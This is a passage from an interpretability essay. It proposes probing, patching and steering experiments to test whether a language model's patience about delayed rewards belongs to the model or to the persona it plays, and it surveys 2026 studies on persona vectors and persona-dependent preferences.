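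The internal evidence weakens the simpler explanation that a model has only a stock reply for each familiar question. If that were so, we wouldn't expect a pattern learned from answers about business plans to change advice about money. The evidence doesn't show whether the general pattern reflects a preference of the model or a trait of the character, because all these experiments steered models that were not playing an assigned impatient character.

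### Testing patience across characters

A better experiment would compare several characters inside one network. Researchers could have an open model answer the same money questions as the default assistant, a heroin user in treatment, a four-year-old and a careful saver. For each character, they would adjust the later sum until the choices split about evenly, so that there was room for a change in either direction. They would then run three tests:

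- **Probing:** Train a probe on the assistant's choices and see whether it predicts the other characters' choices. It would have to do better than simply assuming that they choose as the assistant does.
- **Patching:** Copy the output of one component from the heroin user's run into the assistant's run. If that component sets patience for both, the assistant should become about as impatient as the heroin user while still writing like an assistant.
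- **Steering:** Add the assistant's patience pattern to each character and compare how much k changes.

If different components set each character's patience, the role-play account would fit better, because the assistant's patience would be one portrayal among many. If the same components set patience for every character, including the assistant, that would support the preference account somewhat but not decisively, because a model that only plays roles might also, for efficiency, keep a single setting for the current speaker's patience and change it for each role.

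Researchers would therefore also need to check whether the assistant's own level of patience has a special influence on the characters it plays. They could train the assistant to take sooner rewards, without mentioning any characters, and then measure the characters' patience again. If the saver and the heroin user also became less patient, the assistant's preference would be affecting its portrayals. If they stayed the same, the preference would look like the trait of a single character. Training a control version equally intensively on something else would help rule out general damage to the network.

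### What research on personas suggests so far

Some of the tools for this experiment already exist. Persona vectors are patterns in a model's activations that represent personality traits. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that researchers can find one by comparing the model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and when it is prompted to suppress it. Adding the vector to the activations brings out the trait in many unrelated conversations. They suggest that characters share most of their machinery, because a network of fixed size can do more by reusing its parts, and that persona vectors adjust how this machinery runs.

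In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the activations of three models as they played 275 characters. The activations varied most along an axis from roles close to the default assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to figures such as ghosts and bards. "Impulsive" was among the five traits least like the default assistant in Qwen3-32B, and "patient" was among the five most like it in Llama 3.3 70B. "Patient" here may mean kind to a slow learner rather than willing to wait for money. Even so, a character might become impatient simply because it is unlike the assistant, so the experiment should include a patient character that is unlike the assistant, such as a hermit. Mráz and Shenk also used Qwen3-32B, so researchers could directly measure how much their patience pattern overlaps with this axis.

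A pattern can also change meaning when the model changes roles. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After a role-play conversation about the model's consciousness, the direction gave reversed results for questions on that topic, though it still worked for general science. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the result flipped with each change of speaker. Steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The assistant's patience pattern might therefore fail when the model plays a heroin user because the pattern's meaning has changed, even if the model uses the same components for both characters. Patching and probes trained separately on each character would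 help distinguish a change in meaning from a change in components.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the proposed experiment, but it tested choices between tasks, not between rewards at different times. The researchers trained a probe to predict Gemma-3-27B's choices as the default assistant from its internal activity, then applied it to characters that included a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross. The probe predicted each character's choices better than the assistant's own preferences did, even for Kross, whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. Steering the model with the pattern the probe had found changed every character's choices and could make Kross pick a helpful task over a harmful one. Steering can't simply have made the model follow the persona prompt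 more closely, because Kross's prompt told him to be cruel.

This is evidence that the characters partly share the same machinery. Across all pairs of characters, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences averaged about 0.44. The slacker, who avoids effort and wants whatever is quickest, is the character most like an impulsive person. Of all the probes, the one trained on the slacker was the best at predicting its own character's choices and the worst at predicting other characters' choices. The slacker's preferences may depend heavily on something that matters less to the others, such as how long a task takes.

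Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs that the assistant's preferences underlie those of every character the model plays. When a probe trained on one character made predictions about another, its errors were biased towards the character it was trained on. They were biased no more towards the assistant than towards several other characters, including the mathematician. This is evidence against a shared basis in the assistant's preferences, at least for characters set by a prompt.

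Characters created by training gave mixed results. When the researchers trained the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the assistant's probe barely predicted the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe barely predicted the assistant's (0.05). The cause could be the training or the model's size, since a larger network may have the capacity to represent its characters' preferences separately. In the small Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe at least partly predicted the preferences of all eleven trained characters, including one that other researchers had trained to be impulsive.
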